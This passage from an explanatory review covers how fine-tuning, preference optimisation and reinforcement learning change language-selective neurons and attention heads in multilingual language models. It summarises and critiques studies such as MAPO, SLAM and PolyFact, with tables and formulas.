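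Riemenschneider and Frank call an answer *identifiable* if it keeps its identity in every dictionary that fits the training tasks. They predicted that the two languages would align on identifiable answers, and trained 20 successful models for each combination of tasks. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two languages' states for the same answer. It also gives transfer accuracy, which is how often a classifier trained in one language to recognise whether the result is 0 or 1 is correct in the other, where guessing would get 50%.

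| Training tasks | Identifiable answers | Similarity for 0 | Similarity for other answers | Transfer for 0 | Transfer for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, twice | None | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

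The models trained only on addition stored the two languages' answers in nearly the same eight-dimensional part of the internal state, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the part found for one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points. Both languages therefore depended on the same directions, yet a given answer had unrelated vectors in the two languages. This matches the toy example of "house" and *maison*, except that here the pattern arose through training.

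The comparison with a second copy of addition shows that extra training examples alone don't align the languages. In another control, Riemenschneider and Frank changed the architecture instead of the tasks. They made each language use the same vectors for numbers in questions and in answers, which forces $\delta$ to be zero and so makes zero identifiable from addition alone. Zero in one language then corresponded to zero in another in 35 of 40 tests, compared with 1 of 40 in the standard design. Such a specific correct prediction is good evidence that identifiability matters.

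Identifiability didn't guarantee complete alignment, though. With addition and the larger-number task, reading one language's answers directly through the other's output vocabulary gave the correct number only 12.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. This combination was also hard to learn, and Riemenschneider and Frank needed 72 runs to get 20 models with at least 98% accuracy on every task. Most of the excluded models fell only slightly short, and including them would show whether the result depends on this selection.

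Natural languages have far more relations between words than addition has between numbers. In any language, the word for "earthquake" is related to words for destroyed buildings, suddenness and tsunamis, which leaves few plausible translations. This may be why Leino and Tiedemann's models aligned English with Finnish even without translated pairs, although shared names and accidental translations in ordinary web text may also have helped. Rare words and languages with little text offer fewer relations, so Riemenschneider and Frank expect them to align less reliably.

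## Fine-tuning and preference training: neurons before and after

Fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining and starts from a model that already handles several languages, so one would expect it to change language-selective neurons less. In the most detailed comparison, Zhang and colleagues counted neurons in a model before and after training it to make its answers in other languages resemble its answers in English.

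### Ranking answers by translation probability

Their training method, multilingual alignment as preference optimisation (MAPO), doesn't need anyone to mark the answers. The model answers a maths question once in English and several times in Chinese, for example. A separate translation model then reads the English answer $Y_{en}$ and calculates how probable each Chinese answer *Y* would be as its translation, token by token:

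$$r(Y) = P(Y \mid Y_{en}) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, Y_{en})$$

Suppose the English answer works out that three boxes of 12 eggs contain 36 eggs, then subtracts the five broken ones. A Chinese answer that follows the same steps gets a high probability, while one that adds 3 and 12 gets a lower one. Every two Chinese answers form a pair, and the more probable one counts as better. DPO then minimises

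$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(Y_w \mid X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_w \mid X)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(Y_l \mid X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_l \mid X)}\right)\right]$$

Here *X* is the question, $Y_w$ the better answer and $Y_l$ the worse one. The model in training is $\pi$, its frozen starting copy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant.

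This procedure does not check the maths, so when the English answer is wrong, a Chinese answer with the same mistake ranks above a correct one. But the model is right more often in English than in any other language, so the ranking probably favours correct answers most of the time.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to their two 7B maths models, MistralMathOctopus and MetaMathOctopus. Besides English, they used Chinese, Russian, German, French, Spanish, Japanese, Swahili, Thai and Bengali, with 10,000 pairs for each. They trained with LoRA at rank 64 for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, so even a run on two languages didn't use all its pairs.

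### Small shifts in a mostly stable set

The main neuron counts come from aligning MistralMathOctopus on Chinese and German only. Zhang and colleagues divide neurons into three types, including "specific" neurons, which are highly active on one language, and "related" neurons, which are highly active on several but not all. The base figures are averages over the nine languages other than English.

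| | Specific neurons | Related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, per language | 613 | 2,006 |
| Change in Chinese and German | −37 | +232 |
| Change in the other languages | −36 | +205 |

In the trained languages, the number of specific neurons fell by about 6% and the number of related neurons rose by about 12%. The changes were almost as large in languages that were not in the training data. General neurons, which are highly active on all ten languages, also became more common.

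After alignment, 95.6% of the specific neurons and 92.1% of the related ones were still in the same class. Switching to another set of maths problems changed the specific neurons far more: only 81% stayed the same.

The direction of change also varied between layers. Specific and related neurons both increased in the early layers. They changed in opposite directions in the late layers that prepare the output, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the aligned model relies more on related neurons there. In the last layer, both classes decreased while general neurons increased. The pattern was similar in MetaMathOctopus.

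However, the deactivation tests that support the three-way division used the base model. To show greater reliance on related neurons, Zhang and colleagues would have to deactivate them in both models and compare the damage.

### Whether the selection rule could produce the shift

Part of the shift could come from the way Zhang and colleagues select and classify neurons, because both the 1% quota and the activation threshold are relative to the model being measured. If alignment makes other neurons slightly less active, the threshold falls, and a neuron can change class even if its own activations stay the same. For example, a neuron that is active on 70% of French tokens and 49% of Spanish ones is classified as specific to French at a threshold of 0.50, but as related to both languages at 0.48.

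This reclassification also helps explain why the number of related neurons rose so much more than the number of specific ones fell. When the neuron in the example changes class, French loses a specific neuron and gains a related one, and Spanish gains a related one too. Summed over all languages, each such change removes one specific neuron and adds two or more related ones.

The published counts don't fit the 1% rule either. Each specific neuron belongs to one language, so an average of 613 across nine languages plus 46 for English implies 5,563 specific neurons. But 1% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons is only about 4,590, and that is supposed to include the related neurons too. Presumably the cutoff was looser than described, or the averages were calculated differently.

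The shift may still be real. A moving threshold could just as easily have turned related neurons into specific ones, and a similar pattern appeared in a second model. But changes of 6% and 12% are small enough that the threshold matters. Applying the base model's cutoffs to the aligned model would show how much of the shift remains.

### Gains in languages without training data

Alignment on Chinese and German raised average accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in each language, from 57.8% to 63.6%. The untrained languages other than English gained an average of 6.9 points, more than the 5.0 points for Chinese and German. Zhang and colleagues call improvement in untrained languages "spontaneous multilingual alignment" and suggest that it comes from related neurons that the trained and untrained languages share.

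| Languages in training | Chinese | German | Swahili | French | English | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 61.2 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 75.6 | 57.8 |
| Chinese | 65.2 | 66.4 | 54.8 | 68.8 | 78.4 | 64.1 |
| Chinese, German | 64.0 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 63.6 |
| Swahili, Thai | 68.4 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| All nine | 64.4 | 65.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 76.4 | 62.0 |

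Which languages the model trained on made surprisingly little difference. Chinese did best after training on Swahili and Thai, and Swahili reached 59.2% whether or not it was in the training data. French gained 12 points from training on Chinese alone but only 4 from training on all nine languages, including French. (The nine-language run had the same number of steps, so it saw fewer pairs per language.)

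This pattern may arise because the pairs taught the model something useful in any language, such as setting out its steps as it does in English. Closer links between particular languages wouldn't easily explain it, because each language should then benefit most from its own training data. The neuron counts don't track the gains, since the trained languages gained slightly more related neurons but their accuracy rose less.

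The improvement was also smaller on MSVAMP, a second set of maths problems. The Chinese-German run raised the average from 64.4% to 66.4%, but accuracy in Chinese fell from 67.4% to 66.1%. A useful control would be to train on pairs of correct and incorrect Chinese answers without comparing them to English ones. If that produced the same gains and the same neuron counts, alignment with English wouldn't be the cause.

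### Training only the lower layers to translate into English

In *SLAM*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2025) also aligned other languages with English, but used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. They started from MetaMath, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned on English maths, which scored 65.5% on MGSM in English but only 5.2% in Swahili.

They first looked for the layers that treat languages most differently. For each layer *i*, they calculated the share of neurons $R^i_k$ that was active on questions in each language *k*, and how much this share varied between languages:

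$$\mathrm{MSD}^i = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L}\left(R^i_k - \mu^i\right)^2$$

Here *L* is the set of languages and $\mu^i$ is the average share. For the maths tasks, they used this measure to select the first six layers. They trained only the MLP blocks in those layers, which contain 8% of the 7B model's parameters, to translate maths questions and answers from the same nine languages into English. They used a single model for all nine languages.

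The 7B model's average score on MGSM rose from 38.4% to 49.6%. Thai rose from 5.6% to 44.0%, Bengali from 7.6% to 32.0%, and Swahili to 40.0%, while English stayed almost the same at 64.8%. German, where the model already did well, didn't improve. The training therefore seems to have improved how the model processes questions in languages it had handled poorly, which let it use the maths ability it already had.

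Fan and colleagues report that, in the lower layers of both the 7B and 13B models, more of the neurons active on other languages were also active on English after training. They conclude that greater overlap improves understanding. Some convergence was likely because the upper layers were frozen during training. The lower layers could reduce the loss only by turning a Bengali sentence into states that the upper layers could already use to produce English.

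But the overlap isn't corrected for chance, so it would rise without any convergence if English activated more neurons after training. Fan and colleagues also didn't measure overlap in the models they trained with other methods, one of which trained all the parameters in two stages and reached the same 49.6% on MGSM. If overlap didn't rise in that model, it is unlikely to be the reason for the improvement.

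### Translation training with one language pair per model

A study of Indian languages found the opposite trend in some of its neuron counts. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate in one direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They updated all the weights of each model over three passes through 5 to 10 million sentence pairs.

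They then applied a version of LAPE, with a cutoff of 10% instead of 1%, separately to the source text and the target text. The table gives the counts before and after fine-tuning.

| Text | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English: source (Indian language) | 542 → 1,004 | 701 → 827 | 950 → 2,562 | 546 → 1,094 |
| Into English: target (English) | 1,680 → 3,472 | 1,693 → 3,460 | 2,286 → 3,444 | 2,238 → 3,553 |
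| Out of English: source (English) | 706 → 958 | 686 → 328 | 662 → 516 | 534 → 1,498 |
| Out of English: target (Indian language) | 697 → 743 | 665 → 780 | 557 → 1,370 | 574 → 706 |

When the models learned to translate into English, the number of neurons specialised for the source language rose by 18% to 170%, with most of the new neurons in the first layer. The number for the English target text rose by more in nearly every case, mostly in the upper layers. Gain and colleagues conclude that training mainly strengthened the encoding of the input words, but that description fits only the source text.

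The two English rows are harder to interpret, though, because the text is English in all four columns. The entropy in the second row compares English translations from Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. A low score therefore can't show that a neuron is specialised for English, though the neuron may be responding to the source text earlier in the prompt.

These rows are still useful as a rough check on the method. The third row also contains only English, and the changes in its counts range from a fall of more than half to almost a threefold rise. If counts can change that much when all the text is English, small changes such as Hindi's rise from 697 to 743 mean little. The clearest evidence of greater specialisation is the rise on Hindi, Tamil and Telugu source text and on Tamil target text.

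Even there, the rise may not mean that neurons became more selective. The method always selects 10% of neurons, so the selected ones may instead have passed the activation threshold in more languages.

### The same neurons with different outputs

Gain and colleagues tested whether models trained on different languages use different neurons by listing every neuron's activation rate in each model and comparing the lists. In the middle and upper layers, the lists for two fine-tuned models typically had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Some similarity is expected because activation rates can't be negative. Two unrelated lists of rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The models also started from the same weights, which is another reason to expect similar lists. Even so, 0.98 is high enough to rule out largely separate sets of neurons for the four languages.

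The vectors in the last layers changed much more. Gain and colleagues compared them with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures whether two models place the same sentences in a similar arrangement:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_a, H_b) = \frac{\lVert H_a^{\top} H_b \rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_a^{\top} H_a \rVert_F\; \lVert H_b^{\top} H_b \rVert_F}$$

Each row of $H_a$ or $H_b$ is one model's average state for a sentence, minus the mean over all sentences. The score is 1 if the two models' sets of states are identical up to rotation and overall scale. In the last layer, models that translate out of English scored at least 0.95 against each other on the English source text, but only 0.10 to 0.25 on the target text. Models that translate into English scored 0.78 to 0.89 on the target text. Translating into different languages therefore changed the final states far more than it changed which neurons were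 active.

The study's main purpose was to find out whether such models can be merged into one without further training. The simplest method adds together the changes that fine-tuning made to the base weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The constants $\alpha_i$ set how much each fine-tuned model $\theta_i$ contributes. Gain and colleagues tried this and three more complex methods. The table gives average BLEU scores (higher is better) for the best merged model in each case, and for a single model trained on all four languages together.

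| Translation | Base model | Separate models | Best merged model | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| English into four Indian languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 |

Merging preserved much of the improvement when all the models generated English, but very little when each generated a different language. Replacing the last five layers of the merged English-to-Indian model with those of the matching single-language model raised its score from 3.6 to 7.2, while replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. The last layers are therefore an important source of the conflict, but they can't be the only one, because 7.2 is still far below 18.2.

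Single-pair training also harmed other languages. The English-to-Hindi model's score on Bengali fell from 1.8 to 0.3. The Hindi-to-English model improved on Bengali, from 15.0 to 17.9, but got worse on Tamil. Hindi and Bengali are related, and both were being translated into English, so some of what the model learned about reading Hindi evidently transferred to Bengali.

### Instruction tuning and continued pretraining

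Instruction tuning usually isn't designed to bring languages closer together. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) studied the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. It compared five base models, including models from the Llama-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 families, with their instruction-tuned versions.

They used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in the pronoun, such as Spanish *yo* ("I") and *tú* ("you"). They copied one head's output from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the verb form for *yo*. Repeating this for every head shows which heads matter for agreement in one language, and correlating the results for two languages shows how much the model uses the same heads for both.

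Instruction tuning changed these correlations modestly and in no consistent direction. During the pretraining of BLOOM-1.7B, by contrast, they tended to rise between steps 1,000 and 300,000. This suggests that models learn to share agreement heads across languages during pretraining and that instruction tuning mostly preserves this sharing. However, a correlation could stay stable even if the important heads changed, as long as they changed in the same way in both languages. Gidi and colleagues also tested only verbs that the model conjugated correctly, so their results provide little evidence about languages it handles badly.

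*PolyFact* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on factual questions can also leave neuron counts almost unchanged. But stable counts don't show whether the model still depends on the same neurons.

Le and Li (2026) tested this in *CRANE* by deactivating the same neurons in Llama-2 7B and its chat version. They chose the neurons by applying *layer-wise relevance propagation* to the base model. This method starts from the model's output and divides credit for it among the neurons in each earlier layer. They selected neurons whose credit was unusually concentrated in a few texts in one language. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the base model lost, then the chat model.

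| Neurons deactivated | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 → 3.1 | 6.7 → 1.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 |
| Chinese | 2.1 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 0.3 | 3.8 → 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 → 2.9 | 6.5 → 2.2 | 14.9 → 12.0 |

Le and Li conclude that some of the neurons keep their function after instruction tuning while others change. Deactivating the Vietnamese neurons still severely harmed the chat model's Vietnamese but did much less damage to its English and Chinese, so these neurons had become more specific to Vietnamese. The English neurons were not specific to English even in the chat model, where deactivating them did more damage to Vietnamese than to English.

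The chat model's greater robustness in English may simply reflect its mostly English training. Comparisons across languages are also uncertain because the Vietnamese test used reading comprehension, while the English and Chinese tests used exam questions. Le and Li didn't deactivate random neurons in the chat model or select new neurons there, so their results can't show whether the chat model is more robust to any damage in English, or whether functions moved to other neurons.

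Evidence on continued pretraining is less direct. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, adapted models to new languages with and without English in the training text. Leaving English out didn't affect perplexity in the new language, but early in training the model lost much of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and its weights shifted a great deal. They didn't count neurons, but their results show that a model can predict a new language equally well after different internal changes.

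The order in which a model learns languages may also affect which ones share neurons. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) trained models on 105 language pairs and varied when the second language was introduced. When both languages were present from the start, the number of active neurons they shared did not correlate significantly with their syntactic similarity. A correlation appeared only when the model had time to learn the first language beforehand. Introducing the second language later also meant less training on it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of order and amount of training.

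### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the training objective determines whether languages share more or fewer neurons after training. Zhang and colleagues rewarded answers for matching English ones, and Fan and colleagues trained the same layers to produce English from nine languages. Both found signs of more sharing. But Gain and colleagues trained each model on a single language pair, and several of their counts of selective neurons rose.

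But translating Hindi into English ties the two languages together as directly as Fan and colleagues' training did, so the objectives were almost the same and can't explain the difference by themselves. The other constraints on training are a more likely explanation. In Fan and colleagues' model, the lower layers had to produce states that the frozen upper layers could use, for nine languages at once. In Gain and colleagues' Hindi model, training could change any weight, and there was no penalty for getting worse at Tamil.

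The studies also measured different things, so both results could be true of the same model. Suppose Hindi activates 100 neurons before training, 60 of which English also activates. If training adds 40 neurons that respond to both languages and 10 that respond only to Hindi, the proportion of Hindi's neurons shared with English rises from 60% to 67%, which would suggest more sharing. The number of Hindi-only neurons also rises, from 40 to 50, which would suggest more specialisation.

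Gain and colleagues' models would allow a better test, because some were trained on all four Indian languages together and others on only one. The neuron analysis covers only the single-pair models. Measuring both kinds on the same texts, with cutoffs fixed on the base model, would show whether training on the languages together reduces specialisation when the base model and task stay the same.

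## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

The fine-tuning studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show whether the training method affects specialisation. *PolyFact* allows a closer comparison because researchers at University College London trained the same two models on the same factual questions with SFT and with GRPO, then examined the neurons and attention heads. They conclude that GRPO is associated with "reduced language specialization", which they regard as consistent with languages sharing more of their representations.

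### One reward for twelve languages

The dataset contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where a person died. Each fact has a four-option multiple-choice question, written in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Indonesian, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Bengali. The models were OLMo-2-7B, which learned mostly from English text, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which is more multilingual. Both training methods used LoRA at rank 64.

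SFT taught the model the correct answer in each language separately. For GRPO, the model answered each question eight times in all twelve languages. Each set of twelve answers, or *rollout*, earned a single reward:

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + \mathbb{I}[\text{all twelve correct}]$$

Here $r_\ell$ is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that matches none of the options. The last term adds a one-point bonus, so a perfect rollout scores 13.

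GRPO then compares the eight rewards for the same fact. The *advantage* of rollout *i* determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its answers:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Standard GRPO would make this comparison within each language. When the languages are pooled, a wrong French answer can become more probable because the other eleven answers in its rollout were good. Over many rollouts, these errors should mostly cancel out.

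The researchers expect pooling to concentrate training on facts that the model answers inconsistently across languages, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly in six languages and incorrectly in the other six. All eight rollouts earn 6, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though the disagreement between languages is as large as it can be. If the model also gets the Swahili answer right in two of the eight rollouts, those two earn 7 and have an advantage of 1.73, while the others have −0.58. The training signal therefore depends on variation between rollouts, so a stable disagreement between languages doesn't produce one.

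The bonus probably had little effect on OLMo. OLMo preferred the correct option in all twelve languages for only 1.7% of the test facts before training and 1.9% after GRPO.

### Better recall without more consistent answers

The researchers tested the models on new multiple-choice questions and on KLAR, where the model sees three examples and must write the answer itself, in wording that matches the reference. KLAR covers seven of the training languages and ten held-out ones, such as Dutch, Korean and Vietnamese.

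They also trained the models with two existing methods for making answers consistent across languages. DCO trains a model to give the answer options similar probabilities in every language, while CM-Align uses the model's behaviour in English as the standard for other languages. The table gives each baseline score and the change from it in points. The multiple-choice column covers the nine languages with more training text. RankC measures how similarly a model ranks the options in different languages.

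| Model and method | Multiple choice | RankC | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo before training | 46.7 | 57.3 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| SFT | +4.1 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| Qwen before training | 54.2 | 62.4 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| SFT | +6.9 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
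| GRPO | +5.2 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |

GRPO clearly beat SFT on free recall in both models, including in languages that neither method had trained on. But it didn't make OLMo's multiple-choice answers more consistent across languages, which the reward was meant to do. CM-Align improved OLMo's recall more than GRPO did, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for this kind of transfer.

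The researchers argue that the gains require an objective that links the languages during training. Their experiment can't establish this, because the GRPO and SFT runs differed in several other ways. GRPO trained the model to write short answers and penalised it for writing anything else, which is much closer than SFT to what KLAR tests. It also used up to 40,000 facts, with one fact per batch, while SFT used 64 per batch. If each batch led to one update, GRPO made up to 45 times as many updates, though at half the learning rate. Running GRPO with a separate reward for each language would show how much the link between languages contributes.

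Much of the improvement may have little to do with languages. Before training, OLMo's most common failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number or the word "what", and the researchers attribute most of GRPO's gain to fixing this. Accuracy in English rose too, from 62.9% to 73.8%. The other six trained languages gained 8.0 points on average, so English pulled further ahead of them. The researchers say that training narrowed the spread between strong and weak languages, but this holds only for relative gains. Arabic more than doubled, for example, from 7.9% to 20.7%. (They also describe Russian as having become worse, but their results table shows a gain of 1.6 points and losses only in Greek and Hebrew.)

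They also used the logit lens, which decodes intermediate states into words, to check whether GRPO changed how the model reaches its answers. On one Spanish question, the model before GRPO ranked "London" highly in the later layers, but never *Londres*. After GRPO, *Londres* rose earlier and overtook the English word, which is consistent with better conversion into the output language. However, in languages with the Latin alphabet, GRPO caused nearly as many new conversion errors as it corrected. Most of the new errors in French and Spanish involved proper names, and the researchers suspect that Wikidata often lists the English form of a name as the correct answer in other languages.

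Continued pretraining on parallel text had a different effect from SFT or GRPO. Before applying either method, the researchers trained some copies of the models on 235.5 million tokens of translated TED talks. This made OLMo slightly more consistent across languages, raising its RankC by 1.3 points, but worse at recalling facts. Its KLAR scores fell by 7.5 points in trained languages and 5.0 in held-out ones. Qwen's KLAR scores fell by 8.8 and 12.0 points, respectively.

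### More neurons for English

The researchers applied LAPE to the base, SFT and GRPO versions of OLMo. They used translations of the same TED talks, which largely removes differences in topic between languages. They selected the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons and assigned each to the language in which it was most often active.

SFT barely changed how neurons were assigned to languages. GRPO raised the number of neurons assigned to English from 1,671 to 2,310 and to Chinese from 86 to 102, but lowered the number assigned to Bengali from 424 to 271 and to Swahili from 337 to 232.

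*PolyFact* doesn't give the number of neurons in OLMo. If the model has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, as Llama-2 7B does, the selected 1% is about 3,522 neurons. On that assumption, English had 47% of the selected neurons before GRPO and 66% afterwards. The total for the other eleven languages fell from 1,851 to 1,212, or by 35%. This is close to the falls for Bengali and Swahili, which suggests that the assumed model size is about right.

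Because the quota is fixed, the 639 places that English gained had to come from other languages. Bengali neurons may have become less selective and dropped out, leaving room for English neurons that hadn't changed, or English neurons may have become more selective and displaced Bengali ones that hadn't changed. The counts are the same in both cases, even though specialisation falls in the first and rises in the second.

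Bengali is also a poor example of successful merging. OLMo scored 26.1% on the Bengali multiple-choice questions both before and after GRPO, and guessing would get 25%. KLAR doesn't include Bengali or Swahili. OLMo had 424 Bengali-selective neurons despite scoring near chance, so these neurons may have done little more than detect the Bengali alphabet. Losing a third of them is weak evidence that Bengali content moved into a shared space.

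The large English count is unusual, since English had the fewest language-selective neurons in almost every earlier LAPE study. The selection rule might explain this better than OLMo's mostly English training, because Llama-2's training was mostly English too. Tang and colleagues required a neuron to be active on a large share of tokens in at least one language, whereas *PolyFact* describes no such threshold. Without one, LAPE also selects neurons that respond only to a few words of one language, and an English-dominant model probably has many of these for English. The rise under GRPO may therefore be in these neurons rather than in the more broadly active ones that Tang and colleagues studied.

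The researchers suggest that GRPO pushes the model to rely on English as its most stable foundation. They cite *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's reasoning on a small set of steps, while SFT spreads it over many. That study examined solutions to maths and coding problems, so it supports the suggestion only by analogy. The neuron counts also fit the suggestion badly, because LAPE would stop selecting neurons as English neurons if the model used them for other languages too. A rise in English-selective neurons suggests, if anything, that the model is keeping English separate.

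*PolyFact* also rejects better English as the cause of the rise, because SFT achieved higher English accuracy than GRPO on the multiple-choice questions (77.9% against 76.3%). But that argument doesn't hold in general, because GRPO did better in English on KLAR (73.8% against 67.4%).

### Where the selected neurons moved

To compare the layers in which the selected neurons appear, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If $F(\ell)$ is the share of selected neurons in layers up to $\ell$, the distance between two models is the largest gap between their shares:

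$$D = \max_\ell \left| F_{\text{base}}(\ell) - F_{\text{trained}}(\ell) \right|$$

For SFT, *D* was 0.005, so the shares never differed by more than half a percentage point, or about 18 neurons. For GRPO, *D* was 0.089, or about 313 neurons, and the selected neurons tended to be later in the network. Two random samples of this size from the same distribution would rarely differ by more than 0.03, so GRPO's shift is too large to be sampling noise.

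Some of the shift could come from the larger share of English neurons, if English neurons tend to be in later layers than the rest. To explain the whole shift, the cumulative shares of English and non-English neurons would have to differ by 49 percentage points at some layer, which is possible but a large difference. The researchers also report that neurons for individual languages moved. Those for languages in the Latin alphabet shifted from the final layers towards intermediate ones, while those for languages such as Arabic and Japanese became more concentrated in the final layers.

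They don't claim that the layers in between became independent of language. They caution that the result shows only where language-selective activity occurs, because they didn't deactivate any neurons. In their conclusion they are less careful, and write that GRPO reduces specialisation "in favour of shared cross-lingual computation".

### More shared heads after SFT

Attention heads show nearly the opposite result. The researchers used LAHIS to list the most important heads for each language, then measured how much the lists overlapped. In OLMo, SFT raised the overlap between German and French from 25% to 90%, and between German and Indonesian from 35% to 85%. GRPO generally raised overlap less, although the overlap between Japanese and Chinese rose from 50% to 80%.

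The paper doesn't say how many heads each list contains, but its overlap figures are all multiples of 5%, which fits lists of 20 heads. That would be 2% of the 1,024 heads in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the same cutoff Liu and colleagues used. On that assumption, German and French shared five heads before SFT and 18 afterwards. Two random lists would share fewer than one head on average, or about one if all the heads came from the first eleven layers. The rise is therefore far above chance, but each percentage is based on very few heads.

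GRPO changed the lists of important heads more than SFT did, even though it raised overlap less. Depending on the language, it replaced 70% to 85% of the base model's important heads, compared with 45% to 75% for SFT. GRPO also spread the important heads more widely over the first eleven layers. In the base model, up to half of a language's important heads (ten of 20) were in the first layer. That maximum fell to about 40% after SFT and 20% after GRPO. The researchers found a similar spreading in Qwen.

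Overlap can rise without any head becoming more useful to several languages. According to the researchers, both methods mostly lowered the scores of existing heads, especially in the first layer, and rarely created new important ones. Suppose the German list contains five heads that matter for every language and 15 that matter mainly for German. If training weakens 13 of those 15, the next heads in the ranking replace them. If the replacements matter about equally in German and French, the overlap rises to 90%, even though no shared head has become more important. The scores may also have fallen partly because a more confident model has smaller gradients.

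SFT had high overlap but almost no transfer. Its KLAR score rose by 1.3 points in trained languages and fell by 0.3 in held-out ones, so sharing most of the top-ranked heads evidently isn't enough to make a model recall facts in other languages. The overlap also contradicts the researchers' explanation that SFT transferred poorly in OLMo because its changes ended up in language-specific circuitry.

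Neither measure therefore clearly supports the claim of reduced specialisation. SFT left the neuron counts unchanged, while GRPO lowered them for most languages and raised the count for English. Both methods increased head overlap, SFT more than GRPO. If head overlap measured shared representations, SFT should have transferred better. If having fewer non-English neurons indicated shared representations, the results would fit GRPO's advantage on KLAR, but this evidence comes from one comparison in one model, with a quota that hides the total amount of selectivity.

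The existing models would allow a better test. The researchers trained OLMo with four methods whose KLAR gains range from about zero to 11.8 points, but report neuron and head results only for SFT and GRPO. If a change in specialisation causes transfer, CM-Align should show the largest change. Deactivating the same Bengali, French and English neurons in all the models would show whether the models had come to depend on them less.

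### Reinforcement learning in one language at a time

*PolyFact* trained all its languages together, but reinforcement learning can also transfer better than SFT when training uses a single language. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems in one language and tested it in ten. SFT taught it to reproduce translated solutions, while GRPO rewarded it for correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on MGSM, the set of school maths problems:

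| Training | English | German | Bengali | Swahili | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 33.5 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 31.8 |
| SFT on English | 64.7 | 50.7 | 26.2 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| GRPO on English | 85.8 | 70.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 62.7 |
| SFT on German | 63.9 | 57.5 | 28.8 | 8.4 | 46.3 |
| GRPO on German | 91.0 | 80.5 | 63.3 | 15.9 | 71.5 |

The model trained on English with GRPO scored 21.3 points higher in Bengali than the one trained with SFT. Both scored far above the untrained model, whose 1.2% may partly reflect a failure to put answers in the required format. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, GRPO also produced higher scores than SFT in every language on MGSM.

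GRPO's advantage was less uniform on harder problems. On MMath500, GRPO on English had the higher average, but SFT on English beat it by 5.1 points in German and by less than a point in French and Spanish. On graduate-level science questions, SFT on English averaged 9.8% and GRPO 26.2%, but guessing among the four options should get about 25%. The SFT model probably often failed to give a valid answer, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in reasoning.

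GRPO could succeed in another language without teaching the model to reason in it. After GRPO on German, the model answered none of the German MMath500 problems consistently in German, and in one printed example it worked through the problem in English with a few German nouns. It likewise stopped answering in Chinese after GRPO on Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model could switch to the language it reasoned best in without penalty.

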